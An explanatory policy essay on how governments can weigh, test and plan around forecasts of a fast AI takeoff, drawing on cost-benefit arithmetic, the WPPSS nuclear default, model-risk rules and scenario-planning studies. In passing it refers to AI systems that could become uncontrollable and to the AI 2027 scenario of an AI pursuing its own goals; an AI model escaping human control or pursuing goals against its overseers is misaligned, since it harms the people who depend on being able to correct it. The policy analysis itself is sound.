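The same reasoning can also support opposite policies. Among people preparing for a fast takeoff, those who most fear losing to China can use it to justify a race, and those who most fear losing control of AI can use it to justify a halt. The best reply is to require anyone proposing a measure to estimate how much damage it would prevent and how much it might cause, then compare it with other ways to spend the same money. This doesn't settle whether to race or halt, but it prevents either side from winning just by describing a large enough disaster.

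Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI will probably spread slowly, as earlier technologies did, and that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. Car insurers can count past accidents, and poker players can calculate the odds from the deck. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model, so they rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

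The AI 2027 team replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. *Profoundly Abnormal* points out that people also have to plan for nuclear war, and that forecasters disagree about that too. In one well-known exchange, two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. It also cites the economist Tyler Cowen, who in early March 2020 described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extended the exponential curve and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" distrusted the curve because most of the world, most of the time, doesn't change very quickly. The growthers were right. The reply concludes that great uncertainty is no reason to act as if you were certain of being safe.

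That is a good reply to anyone who would do nothing, but one case in which the growthers won doesn't show how often they win. To decide whether to pay for testers, a government doesn't need to know whether p is 5% or 20%. It only needs to be confident that p is above the break-even chance of 1%. But if estimates are wrong by orders of magnitude, even that confidence may be unjustified. If the true chance were 0.1%, a hundredth of the estimate, the testers would cost $1 billion and avoid an expected loss of only $0.1 billion.

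A more practical objection is that some preparation does harm if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences for developers or a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These limits could help if a single AI system might become uncontrollable. If AI is ordinary, they would concentrate the market in a few companies, and a flaw in one widely used model would expose everyone who relied on it. Something similar happened in the 2000s, when computer worms spread quickly because so many people used Windows. Fewer outside researchers would also have the access needed to study the models' safety.

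The formula can include this harm. Suppose a licensing law costs $1 billion to run, avoids a loss of $100 billion in a fast takeoff and does $10 billion of harm if there isn't one. Without the harm, its break-even chance would be 1%. With it, the law is worthwhile only if

100p > 1 + 10(1 − p)

which means p has to be above 10%. A modest side effect has made the law ten times harder to justify.

Kapoor and Narayanan add that such restrictions tend to grow. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they argue that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a government determined to keep dangerous abilities away from the public would have to restrict first new releases, then open models, and perhaps eventually the movement of researchers. They compare this with US attempts to control encryption software.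 The government restricted exports, proposed compulsory back doors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption code. The courts and later administrations undid most of these restrictions, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible.

Some choices on the other side are just as hard to undo, though. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, whereas a government can repeal a licensing law. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some of the policies they favour, such as encouraging open releases, might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course. Each view of AI's future therefore comes with policies that would be harmful if the other is right. But both sides could support early warning systems, more technical staff in government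 and protection for whistleblowers, which are useful however fast takeoff is.

Early warnings can also damage credibility. Hinton's forecast about radiologists is now used to argue against regulating AI in general. The Townhall article that reported his admission argued that if he could be so wrong, politicians shouldn't legislate on weaker guesses. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus makes the more serious accusation that people who warned of imminent AGI in order to slow AI down have sped it up. He thinks they gave the companies free publicity and helped convince the White House that AI was vital to the nation's survival.

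Marcus argued in part that the forecasts were far too fast, and Todd's later scoring counts against that, at least for capabilities. Marcus could still be right about the warnings' effect, since an accurate warning can start a race as easily as a false one. But that's hard to test, because the companies were making similar predictions to raise money and would have done so anyway. Forecasters can limit the damage to their credibility by giving probabilities, and governments can limit the damage to theirs by choosing measures they could defend even if takeoff never came. Neither safeguard does much to reduce the risk of encouraging a race.

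Waiting for better evidence might seem to avoid all these costs, but it has its own. The AI Futures Project's authors list several problems that people now wish earlier generations had tackled sooner, including antibiotic resistance and the shortage of housing in big cities. To see how much delay matters, take the infrastructure programme in the table, which is worth an expected $20 billion if it starts now. Suppose that by waiting a year the government would learn for certain whether takeoff will be fast. It would then spend the $20 billion only in the 10% of cases where the programme is needed. If s is the chance that it would still be in time, waiting is worth

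0.1 × s × (400 − 20) = 38s

This is more than 20 only if s is above about 53%. So even with perfect information at the end of the year, the government should wait only if it would probably still have time to act. Real information would be much worse. In the example with 5% improvements, even Li and colleagues' ideal observer needed more than half the time before the explosion to recognise it.

### When preparing was expensive

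American electricity planning in the 1970s offers some historical evidence on whether preparation is cheap. For most of the period after the Second World War, electricity use grew by 7% a year while prices steadily fell, according to *Electric Utilities*, a document in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. At that rate, demand doubles about every ten years. Large power stations take years to build, so utilities had to order them long before they knew whether customers would need the power.

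Electricity planners knew that building too much capacity and building too little have unequal costs. EPRI Journal (1978), the magazine of the industry's research institute, described a model for weighing the two, and insisted that planners count what blackouts cost consumers and society as well as the price of power. Counting those costs makes a shortage look worse, which strengthens the case for extra power stations.

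But demand stopped growing at the old rate. The industry's reliability council, NERC, had published a national forecast every year since 1974. *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future* (Nelson, Peck and Uhler, 1989) found that the forecasts were too high and that NERC lowered its projected growth rate every year, a run of one-way revisions that suggests bias. An earlier study, *NERC summary load forecasts*, attributed the errors to a slower economy and high prices that lasted longer than forecasters expected, or to a failure to see how strongly customers would respond to those prices. By 1984, many utilities had far more capacity than they needed (National Regulatory Research Institute, 1984).

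The most expensive mistake was in the Pacific Northwest. The Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sells power from the Columbia River's dams, had warned since the 1960s that the region would run short of electricity. A group of public utilities called the Washington Public Power Supply System set out to build five nuclear plants. In June 1976, Bonneville formally notified its customers that it wouldn't be able to meet their growing needs by the mid-1980s. The next month, 88 public utilities signed contracts to pay for the last two plants, Projects 4 and 5, whether or not the plants ever produced power.

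The forecast behind these contracts was partly circular. According to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council's history, Bonneville prepared forecasts for many small utilities, which passed them to a regional committee. The committee added them to everyone else's and reported the total to Bonneville, which then used it to argue that the region needed the plants. In *Bonneville Power Administration And Rural Electrification Administration Actions And Activities* (1982), Congress's auditors at GAO reported no sign that Bonneville had independently checked the methods or assumptions. GAO suggests one reason may have been that the forecast growth of 6% to 7% matched projections for the rest of the country. Those projections were also wrong. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, had 17 reactors under construction in 1978 and had put eight of them on hold by 1982.

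Some people foresaw the error. Environmentalists had pressed Seattle into commissioning its own forecast, which predicted that people would use less electricity as prices rose and that saving energy could replace new plants. The city council refused to join Projects 4 and 5. In July 1976, a consultant working for Bonneville reached a similar conclusion, finding that conservation could cost as little as one-sixth as much as nuclear power. Bonneville withheld the report until October, after the utilities had signed.

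*Default for Washington Power?* (Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, 1983) reports that the region's planners had expected electricity demand to grow by 7% a year during the 1970s, which would have almost doubled it. Demand grew by 4% a year, or about 48% over the decade. Meanwhile, the estimated cost of the five plants rose from $7 billion to $24 billion. Utilities passed the costs on to customers, and higher prices slowed demand further, so building plants to meet the forecast added to its error.

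The Supply System cancelled Projects 4 and 5 in January 1982. It defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds in August 1983, after the state's supreme court ruled that Washington's public utilities had never had the authority to sign the contracts. This was then the largest municipal default in American history. Bondholders eventually got back about 10 cents on the dollar, according to The Bond Buyer's *WPPSS*. Bonneville raised its rates four times between 1979 and 1983, to more than six times their starting level. Only one of the five plants produced power. Bonneville's customers will be paying off debt until 2044, and in 2020 they paid $87 million for two unfinished plants.

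The forecast did not cause all of this. The Supply System designed the plants while it was building them, so crews kept having to redo finished work. It also borrowed money to pay the interest on its earlier loans, and by 1981 that interest took 45 cents of every dollar it borrowed for Projects 4 and 5. Too little capacity would also have been expensive, but the case shows that over-preparing isn't always cheap. The utilities saw the plants as insurance against a shortage and hadn't allowed for how much the cost of building them might rise.

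The same thing could happen to a programme to prepare for takeoff. If the $20 billion infrastructure programme in the table overran as badly as the nuclear plants, it would cost about $69 billion, and the chance of a fast takeoff at which it breaks even would rise from 5% to 17%. A government that correctly put that chance at 10% would still have made a bad investment.

Large preparations that are hard to reverse, such as a national programme to race to AGI with multi-year data centre contracts, are most like the nuclear plants. The Supply System had no use for a reactor that was 65% complete. Hiring AI testers is closer to Seattle's conservation plan, because a government could give the testers other work within months if takeoff turned out to be slow.

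## Independent testing of takeoff models

"Testing a model" can mean several different things, and an official who commissions the wrong kind of test can come away with false confidence. For example, independent testers could have checked every sum in Bonneville's electricity forecasts and still missed the planners' main mistake, which was assuming that demand would keep growing at the old rate.

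### Four kinds of test

Testers verify a model by checking that its code matches its written description. They can read the two side by side, or write a new program from the description alone and see whether it gives the same results. In sensitivity analysis, they change the assumptions to see how much the results change. In outcomes analysis, they compare past predictions with what happened. They also judge whether the model is fit for purpose, meaning that it can be used to answer the question the decision depends on.

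| Test | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Bugs, and numbers in the code that differ from those in the text | A wrong equation that someone coded correctly |
| Sensitivity analysis | A result that depends on one doubtful number or one choice of curve | A cause that nobody thought to add |
| Outcomes analysis | Wrong growth rates, and ranges that are too narrow | Errors that matter only once AI does the research |
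| Fitness for purpose | A sound model applied to the wrong question | Bugs and bad data |

Sensitivity analysis is difficult when a model has many settings. The AI Futures Model has 33, and testing a high and a low value for each, one at a time, takes 66 runs but doesn't show how the effect of one setting depends on the others. Trying every combination of the high and low values would take more than eight billion runs, so modellers usually draw combinations at random. To find structural errors, they also have to change the model's equations.

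A model can do well on the other three tests and still be unfit for a particular decision. The AI Futures Model simulates research at a leading AI company. A security agency could reasonably use it to decide how soon it needs AI testers, but a labour ministry couldn't use it to decide when to expand retraining, because the model leaves out how quickly employers adopt AI.

### What testers can do before a takeoff

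Testers can't fully validate a takeoff model before a takeoff, because the data so far come from years when people directed the research. A model could fit those data perfectly and still be wrong about what happens once AI directs the research. But testers can check a model's shorter-term predictions and its individual equations before a takeoff.

One way to check a model's predictions is to fit it to data up to, for example, the end of 2024 and then predict the following two years. This is weaker evidence than a real forecast, because the modellers may have chosen their equations knowing what happened. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend regular forecasting tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away.

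A tournament needs enough questions to distinguish a reliable model from an overconfident one. Suppose a modeller gives 80% ranges for ten independent milestones, and a tester rejects the model if five or fewer outcomes fall inside them. If the ranges are as reliable as the modeller believes, the tester will wrongly reject the model only 3% of the time. If the ranges contain the outcome only half the time, the tester will correctly reject it 62% of the time. With 20 questions and a cut-off of 12, that rises to 87%. Real milestones aren't independent, since one surprise can affect many of them, so a tournament needs more questions than in this example.

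Forecasters who do well on one subject may not do well on another. A tournament run by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015 showed that some people consistently predict geopolitical events better than others. But in an experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, which Sarma and colleagues describe, skilled forecasters of this kind underestimated progress on AI benchmarks by the widest margin. Machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, while the skilled forecasters' predictions were still too low.

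Testers can also run rival models on the same inputs. Suppose one model predicts a takeoff of one year and another predicts six. If swapping their inputs changes the first prediction only to a year and a half and the second only to five years, most of the disagreement comes from the equations, and better data on the inputs would do little to settle it.

### Experiments on returns to research

The returns to research, r, are especially valuable to test because they determine whether growth explodes in the simplest takeoff model. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI tried to estimate r from existing data but concluded that the data weren't good enough.

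One of their methods compares the growth of AI software with the growth of OpenAI's research inputs after November 2022:

r = g_A / (ε · g_K + (1 − ε) · g_L)

Here g_A, g_K and g_L are the yearly growth rates of software efficiency, compute spending and staff, measured on a logarithmic scale. Increasing compute by 1% has the same effect as increasing all research inputs by ε%, so ε measures how strongly research depends on compute. Ho and Whitfill put software growth at 1.1 (about threefold a year), compute at 1.3 (3.7-fold), staff at 0.85 (2.3-fold) and ε at about two-thirds. With these figures, r is about 0.96, just below the threshold for an explosion.

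But OpenAI also uses ideas from universities and other companies. Including outside researchers would probably lower the growth rate of inputs, because academic research has grown more slowly. If including them lowered the combined rate from 1.15 to 0.9, r would be 1.22 and the model would predict an intelligence explosion.

Counting published papers instead of one company's inputs doesn't solve this problem. Researchers developed "residual connections", a way of linking a network's layers, for computer vision, and today's language models use them too. Counting only language papers misses that work, but adding all vision papers includes a lot of irrelevant research.

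The software data are no better, because Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate over several years, not a reliable series showing when progress sped up or slowed down. Many combinations of λ and β fit a single average, so the data don't show how soon an explosion would come.

Compute and staff have also grown together, so past data are little help in predicting what would happen if research labour grew and compute didn't. Under one standard formula for combining compute and labour, holding compute fixed would cut r to a third of its estimated value. Even Ho and Whitfill's highest central estimate, 1.9, would fall to about 0.6.

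They propose experiments to separate these causes:

- Give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each group improves AI software. If extra compute makes little difference, AI researchers could achieve a lot with a fixed stock of chips.
- Try new algorithms in training runs of increasing size. If gains in small runs reliably carry over to large ones, researchers will need fewer expensive experiments.
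- Control the algorithms and the training data separately, to find out how much of what looks like better software is really better data.

To separate the gains from better algorithms and better data, a team could train models with every combination of old and new algorithms and old and new data. If new data produced most of the gain, an intelligence explosion would depend on whether AI could keep improving the data, which it might do by filtering text or writing new problems.

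Ordinary company records are biased because managers tend to give the most chips to the most promising projects. Assigning compute budgets at random would avoid this bias, but the experiment would cover only a narrow range of conditions. Giving some teams four times as much compute as others doesn't show what would happen if a company had a million AI researchers sharing today's chips. Testing algorithms at full scale would also take as much compute as training a leading model, which only a few companies can afford. The experiments could rule out some values of r and some equations, but they wouldn't reproduce the conditions of a takeoff.

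### RAND's findings on the field

Few people are doing any of this testing. Sarma and colleagues at RAND found that single teams or individuals had built most of the influential models, and that outsiders hadn't systematically tried to reproduce the results, find coding errors or vary the assumptions. Titotal's audit is an exception, but it was one person's work, not an institution's. The RAND team's finding is a broad judgement about the field rather than a count of replications. The team didn't review the literature systematically, and language models drafted most of the report, which the researchers then checked and revised.

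Outside testers also depend on AI companies for data, because the companies own the most informative evidence, such as records of code changes and internal measures of productivity. Toner and colleagues found that public evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases.

Even data that looks independent may not be. OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems didn't know this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. A forecaster who relied on the scores would have wanted to know about OpenAI's funding and access, though they don't show that OpenAI misused the problems.

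Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent teams reproduce the leading models and build competing models with different structures. They also recommend that "red teams" look for plausible futures in which each forecast fails, and that the assumptions behind the main models be compared publicly. Testers should be independent of the companies whose progress they are forecasting, and should work in several places, including universities, governments and charities, so that the work continues if one funder loses interest.

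They accept that if AI advances as fast as the shortest forecasts predict, much of this would come too late. Reproducing an existing model is the best place to start because it requires no new institution or company secrets.

### The West Coast rail franchise

The British government has required departments to test their important models since a costly mistake over a railway contract. In August 2012, the Department for Transport announced that it intended to give First Group the West Coast franchise, which runs trains between London and Glasgow. Virgin, which had run the line since 1997, took legal action. While preparing its defence, the department found serious errors in its own work, and in October it cancelled the competition. By December, staff and advisers had cost £8.9 million, according to the National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition*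 (2012).

The department wanted the winning bidder's parent company to provide a loan in case the franchise earned less than expected. Officials calculated the size of the loan using a model that colleagues had built for internal discussions about a different part of the contract. Nobody checked the model further before this new use.

Local Government Lawyer's *DfT was aware of risk of legal challenge over West Coast franchise* reports that the model's figures left out inflation, but the department treated them as if they included it. At 3% inflation, for example, £100 million in today's money becomes £134 million in ten years. Correcting the mistake would have made the required loans significantly larger. Careful verification should have caught the mistake, and a fitness-for-purpose check would have tested whether the model suited its new use.

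Officials also misreported how the loans had been set, which testing the model wouldn't have revealed. The official *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012) found that a committee had used its own discretion to set them at £190 million for First and £40 million for Virgin. But officials told more senior colleagues and ministers that the figures came from 500 economic scenarios in the model. One paper had attributed First's figure to "the view taken by the Department", but the draft for the next committee left those words out.

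If an official presented Lifland's adjusted 60% chance of a takeoff within three years as the model's result in a briefing, they would be repeating the transport department's mistake.

The National Audit Office found that managers took too much comfort from the department's reviews. The reviewers had a limited remit and often relied on the department to point out problems. No single senior person was in charge of the competition, so nobody was well placed to notice problems building up.

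### The Macpherson review and the AQuA Book

Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, then reviewed models across government. Departments reported just under 500 models whose failure could cause serious financial, legal or reputational damage. According to HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (2013), every one had been tested by its developers or reviewed by colleagues to at least some extent, but only about a third had been audited.

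Macpherson recommended that each of these models have one senior owner throughout its life. When officials use a model's results to advise ministers, he said, they should summarise the checks, and the owner should confirm that users understand the main assumptions and limits. He also suggested that departments publish a list of their critical models.

The government turned these ideas into a handbook, now revised as the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025). It divides the work between four roles. A commissioner asks for the analysis, an analyst does it, an assurer checks it and an approver confirms that the checks were adequate. On small projects, one person can fill several roles, but the analyst and the assurer must always be different people. Analysts should also record who made each assumption, who approved it, how reliable it is and how much it affects the result.

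Departments have followed the rules unevenly. Nine years after Macpherson's review, their registers listed 962 critical models, but only 9 of the 17 departments surveyed had published a register. The National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022) also reports that the public could find no information about 45 of the 75 models sampled. Departments also used six definitions of a critical model, so a model that one department tested closely might not have appeared on another's register.

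### Bank rules and the London Whale

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and another bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, jointly issued similar guidance for American banks. On 17 April 2026, regulators replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Banks don't have to follow it, and regulators won't criticise them just for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices.

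The regulators recommend "effective challenge", which means criticism from people who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective and have enough influence to get it changed. They also advise banks to keep an inventory of their models and look for assumptions or data that several models share, since one mistake could affect them all. The same advice would help an official comparing takeoff forecasts, many of which rely on METR's time horizons.

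The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly, and the regulators plan to ask for views on how banks should manage them (OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026)). That exclusion applies to AI that banks use as a model. A takeoff model is a set of ordinary equations about AI, so the guidance's testing methods would suit it.

Having reviewers isn't enough, as JPMorgan Chase found in 2012. Traders in its London investment office had built up huge positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The bank limited the office's "value at risk", an estimate of the loss the office would exceed on only about one day in twenty. In January the office went over a limit, and by the end of the month the bank's model reviewers had approved a new model that cut the measured risk by about half.

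The bank's own investigation later found that staff ran the model by copying figures between spreadsheets by hand. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the formula gave a change of 4.8% instead of 9.5%. The reviewers had noticed weaknesses in how the office ran the model but approved it on condition that the office fix them. The office never fully did so. The investigation also found signs that pressure from the office had rushed the review.

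The bank lost more than $6 billion. The faulty model made the risk look smaller while the positions grew, though it didn't make the traders take those positions, and they broke other limits too. On paper, the reviewers had the independence regulators wanted, but they didn't have enough influence to keep the model out of use until it was fixed.

### Adapting the rules to takeoff models

A government department doesn't usually build the takeoff model it relies on, so it can't appoint an owner for the model itself, but it can appoint one for each use. When officials decide that an existing model meets their needs, the Treasury already expects them to take responsibility for making sure that it suits the new purpose.

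The owner could keep a short entry in a public register, next to the statement of assumptions. An entry for an agency planning when to hire AI testers might look like this.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and version | AI Futures Model, August 2026, Kokotajlo's settings |
| Decision | Finish hiring 50 testers by mid-2027 |
| Owner | The agency's head of testing |
| Independent reviewer | A statistician from another department |
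| Tests | Code verified; main settings varied; short-term predictions due for scoring in February 2027 |
| Changes made by judgement | The agency added a 20% chance of a slowdown |
| Expires | When a new version appears, or if the leading companies stop frontier training for three months |

The version and expiry date matter because takeoff models change often. In August 2026, an agency still using Kokotajlo's December 2025 median for the Automated Coder would have been planning for a date about two years later than he expected at that time.

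The reviewer needs the power to stop the agency from using the model, or at least to raise an objection directly with whoever makes the decision. Otherwise the agency could do what JPMorgan did and accept a promise to fix the problems later.

### Cost, speed and the shortage of experts

Testing doesn't have to cost much. The Treasury distinguishes between a full audit of a model's calculations, which takes a lot of work but may be needed only once, and a quicker check that the results are reasonable, which should be repeated every time officials use the model. The AI Futures Project paid its two outside critics only $1,000 in total. A department planning to spend $20 billion based on a takeoff forecast could afford a far more thorough review.

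Reviewing models quickly enough is harder. The AI Futures Project updates its forecasts every few months, so a six-month review might be out of date before it was finished. Testers could instead review the full model once, then, for each new version, check only the changes and rerun a standard set of tests, such as whether the model still gives sensible values for past years.

Sometimes officials will have to act before anyone has finished testing a model. The Government Analysis Function advises checking the riskiest parts first and telling whoever commissioned the analysis what remains unchecked. The Federal Reserve suggests limiting how a bank uses a model in the meantime. Similarly, a government might use an untested takeoff model to help time a hiring round that it could easily reverse, but not to set a figure in a law.

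Independent AI experts are scarce because the field is small and many of its members discuss their forecasts with each other, but some tests don't require them. A software engineer can check that a model's code matches its description, and a statistician can vary its settings and score its predictions. Departments can save AI experts for checking the equations that describe AI research and judging whether the model suits the decision. The Government Analysis Function suggests sharing reviewers between departments or hiring them from universities. HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, has a small team that reviews a sample of its most important models.

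AI can do some of the checking too. Sarma and colleagues used language models to help verify their references, although people had to correct invented citations in the AI-written drafts. They also watched for blind spots the models might share. Shared blind spots would be a particular concern if several AI systems reviewed the same forecast.

Britain's energy department trains reviewers on a model in which its staff have planted errors. The same method could help estimate how many errors a review of a takeoff model has missed. Suppose someone plants ten errors in a copy of the model, and the reviewers find six of them along with nine genuine errors. If the genuine errors are about as hard to spot as the planted ones, the reviewers have found roughly 60% of the genuine errors, so there are about 15 in total and six remain. This estimate would be too low if the worst errors are causes the model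 leaves out, which are much harder to notice than a faulty formula.

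## Scenario planning and its limits

Even after thorough testing, several takeoff models will probably remain plausible, each with a different forecast. Scenario planning lets planners decide without first choosing between them. They describe a few contrasting futures, then check how each option would turn out in every one. Paul Schoemaker, a management scholar who helped popularise the method, describes it in *Scenario Planning* (MIT Sloan Management Review) as a disciplined way to imagine possible futures.

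Scenario planning is meant to show where a plan would fail rather than how likely it is to fail, so a set of scenarios usually doesn't give the date or probability that a forecast would. It also differs from writing a single detailed story such as AI 2027. A story can make one future vivid, but planners have to test a plan against at least two futures to discover that it works in only one.

Government agencies in the United States and France began using scenarios in the 1950s to plan policies whose effects would last decades. The oil company Shell took up the method in the late 1960s and made it famous by responding well when oil prices jumped in 1973. By 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000 companies reported using it, as Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) recount in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*.

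### The method

Scenario planning usually has five steps:

1. Choose the decision. "Should we open a second AI testing laboratory next year?" is a better starting point than "What will AI do to the country?"
2. Find the uncertainties that matter most to that decision. Anything fairly certain belongs in every future, and anything that wouldn't affect the choice can be left out.
3. Combine different outcomes of those uncertainties into contrasting futures, and drop combinations that make no sense.
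4. Test each option in each future, noting what works everywhere and what works only in some.
5. Name early signs that would show which future is arriving.

The third step takes a lot of work because the combinations multiply. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of futures for British officials, grew out of a 2023 version that had five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, or 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The office removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the final five. The 2026 version has six uncertainties, so the same method would start with 64 combinations.

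Scenario planning is much easier to manage with only two uncertainties, which give four futures if each has two possible outcomes. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) uses the pace of AI progress and how ready workers are for it.

### One policy in four futures

Takeoff speed and diffusion speed make good scenario axes because neither determines the other. Sarma and colleagues point out that regulation, public opposition or the cost of reorganising companies could slow the adoption of even very capable AI.

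Suppose a labour ministry is considering a retraining programme for people who lose office jobs to AI, with 50,000 places a year on one-year courses. In a fast takeoff, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence within a year, and in a slow one it takes ten. If diffusion is fast, most employers adopt each new generation of AI within two years, and if it is slow, they take 15. The table shows how many people would need a place, using invented numbers.

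| | Slow diffusion | Fast diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | 20,000 people a year. The courses work, but most places are empty. | 200,000 people a year. The courses work, but three-quarters of applicants miss out. |
| Fast takeoff | 20,000 people a year. Everyone gets a place, but AI can already do many of the jobs the courses lead to. | A million people a year. 95% miss out, and AI takes many of the new jobs before students finish. |

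The programme's fixed number of places is a problem when diffusion is fast, and the length and content of its courses are a problem when takeoff is fast. The ministry could let the number of places rise with applications and offer shorter courses for work that needs a person present, such as care or electrical repair. Even then it couldn't retrain a million people a year, so it would also need a way to support people who had no job to train for.

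Planners can easily overlook a scenario that combines fast takeoff with slow diffusion. A company or government has AI far beyond human ability, but unemployment stays low, so the labour ministry sees no emergency. The urgent work would fall to a security agency, and changing the retraining programme would not help.

Most takeoff models cover only the first axis, so a ministry that tested its programme against one of them would find the problem with the courses but not the shortage of places. The ministry would also need early signs for both axes. For takeoff, it could watch how much AI speeds up overall progress at the leading companies. For diffusion, it could watch hiring for junior office jobs and the share of employers that let AI finish work without a person checking it.

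### Experiments on scenarios

Few experiments have tested whether scenarios improve people's judgement, and the results conflict. In 1993 Schoemaker reported that MBA students gave wider ranges for quantities such as profit margins and market share after they had worked through scenarios. This was probably an improvement, since people's ranges are usually too narrow. But the study had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges on a second attempt even without the scenarios. Schoemaker also found that asking students for reasons an extreme outcome might happen could make their ranges narrower, because they didn't believe the reasons they came up with. A far-fetched takeoff scenario could leave an official more certain that nothing unusual will happen.

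Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek got the opposite result in 1996, this time with a control group. Psychology undergraduates made 50-year forecasts of things such as world population and Chicago's murder rate. Those who had read one or more scenarios were more confident than those who hadn't. Phadnis and colleagues suggest the results may differ because of the experiments' designs or because Schoemaker's students knew more about the topics. If knowledge is the reason, officials who are new to AI may react more like the undergraduates.

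Scenarios may also reduce framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when someone describes the same facts as a gain or as a loss. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested this on 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced the bias and improved decision quality more than traditional strategy tools did. However, the students rated their own decisions, so the second result is weak evidence that they decided better.

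Scenario planning may also make people more willing to abandon a plan. *Overcoming strategic persistence* describes a business game in which players had to change a previously successful strategy to win. Working through multiple scenarios helped them switch, although how much depended on how well they had been doing. An agency that has built its budget around one takeoff date might need similar help.

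Phadnis and colleagues ran more realistic tests at three workshops where American transport agencies were planning for the next 30 years. Company executives, government planners and other experts judged real investments in roads, railways and ports. At the first two workshops, participants gave their views before the exercise, after a morning on one randomly assigned scenario, and after an afternoon comparing all the scenarios.

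At the second workshop, the scenarios changed about 70% of individual judgements by the end of the day, but average confidence was 81% both before and after. During the morning session, experts had moved towards investments that suited their own scenario. Among the judgements that changed, 63% of those about investments useful in that scenario became more favourable, compared with 47% overall. An official who has read only AI 2027 is in roughly the same position as these experts after the morning session, having considered only one scenario.

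The third workshop tested whether comparing several scenarios made people prefer flexible plans. At first, 65% of the recommendations were to commit to specific projects, the least flexible option. By the end, this had fallen to 50%. There was no control group, so it's hard to know how much of the change came from the scenarios rather than a day of discussion. Still, this is the best evidence that scenarios encourage a preference for flexibility, which is useful when nobody knows which takeoff model is right.

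### Why a detailed story is unlikely

Every extra step in a story makes the whole story less likely, but the story can still seem likely because each step follows naturally from the one before. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

These chances take the earlier steps into account, which matters when the steps are linked. If two events each have a 50% chance, but the second has a 90% chance when the first happens, both will happen 45% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent. A story still can't be more likely than its least likely step. Lifland put the chance of the AI's particular goals at no more than about 20%, so AI 2027 as a whole can't be more likely than that.

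People often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than a broader one that includes it. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 professional forecasters at a conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. A suspension must be at least as likely as both events together, since it counts with or without an invasion. But the average estimate was 0.14% for a suspension and 0.47% for both events. The invasion gave people a reason for the break in relations, which made the combination seem more than three times as likely. Tversky and Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy in a 1983 paper, *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*.

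Imagining several futures doesn't necessarily make forecasts more accurate. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which experts imagined detailed routes to different futures for Canada and Japan. They then rated many of these futures as more likely, so the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were especially prone to this error.

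It is easy to check whether an official's probabilities add up to 100%. If an official leaves a workshop thinking there is a 50% chance of a fast takeoff, a 45% chance of a slow one and a 35% chance of neither, the total is 130%. Dividing each by 1.3 gives about 38%, 35% and 27%. This corrects the total but not any bias towards the most vivid future, so officials should also write down their probabilities before the workshop and explain any changes afterwards.

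### The war-game defence

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that a scenario can be useful without being the most likely path, and compares it to a war game about an invasion of Taiwan. Nobody can predict exactly how such a war would go, but playing it out leaves people better prepared and less surprised. A fast takeoff could also still be likely even if a particular story about it is not, because many other sequences of events could lead to one.

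Lifland told AXRP that there is a trade-off between detail and probability. A vague account is more likely to be right, but gives readers less to disagree with or build on. He also explained why a realistic story should include some unlikely events. A dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening each month has about a 67% chance of happening at least once in three years (1 − 0.97³⁶), but a writer who always picks the most likely next step will never include it.

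Writing out the details can also expose a weak plan. The AI 2027 team looked for a good ending that would still work if making AI safe took longer than two or three months, but couldn't find one with believable international politics. The happier of the scenario's two endings therefore depends partly on luck. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends testing policies the same way. For example, someone proposing an AI treaty should work out how countries that would otherwise be racing might try to escape it, and what would happen if AI took longer to arrive than expected.

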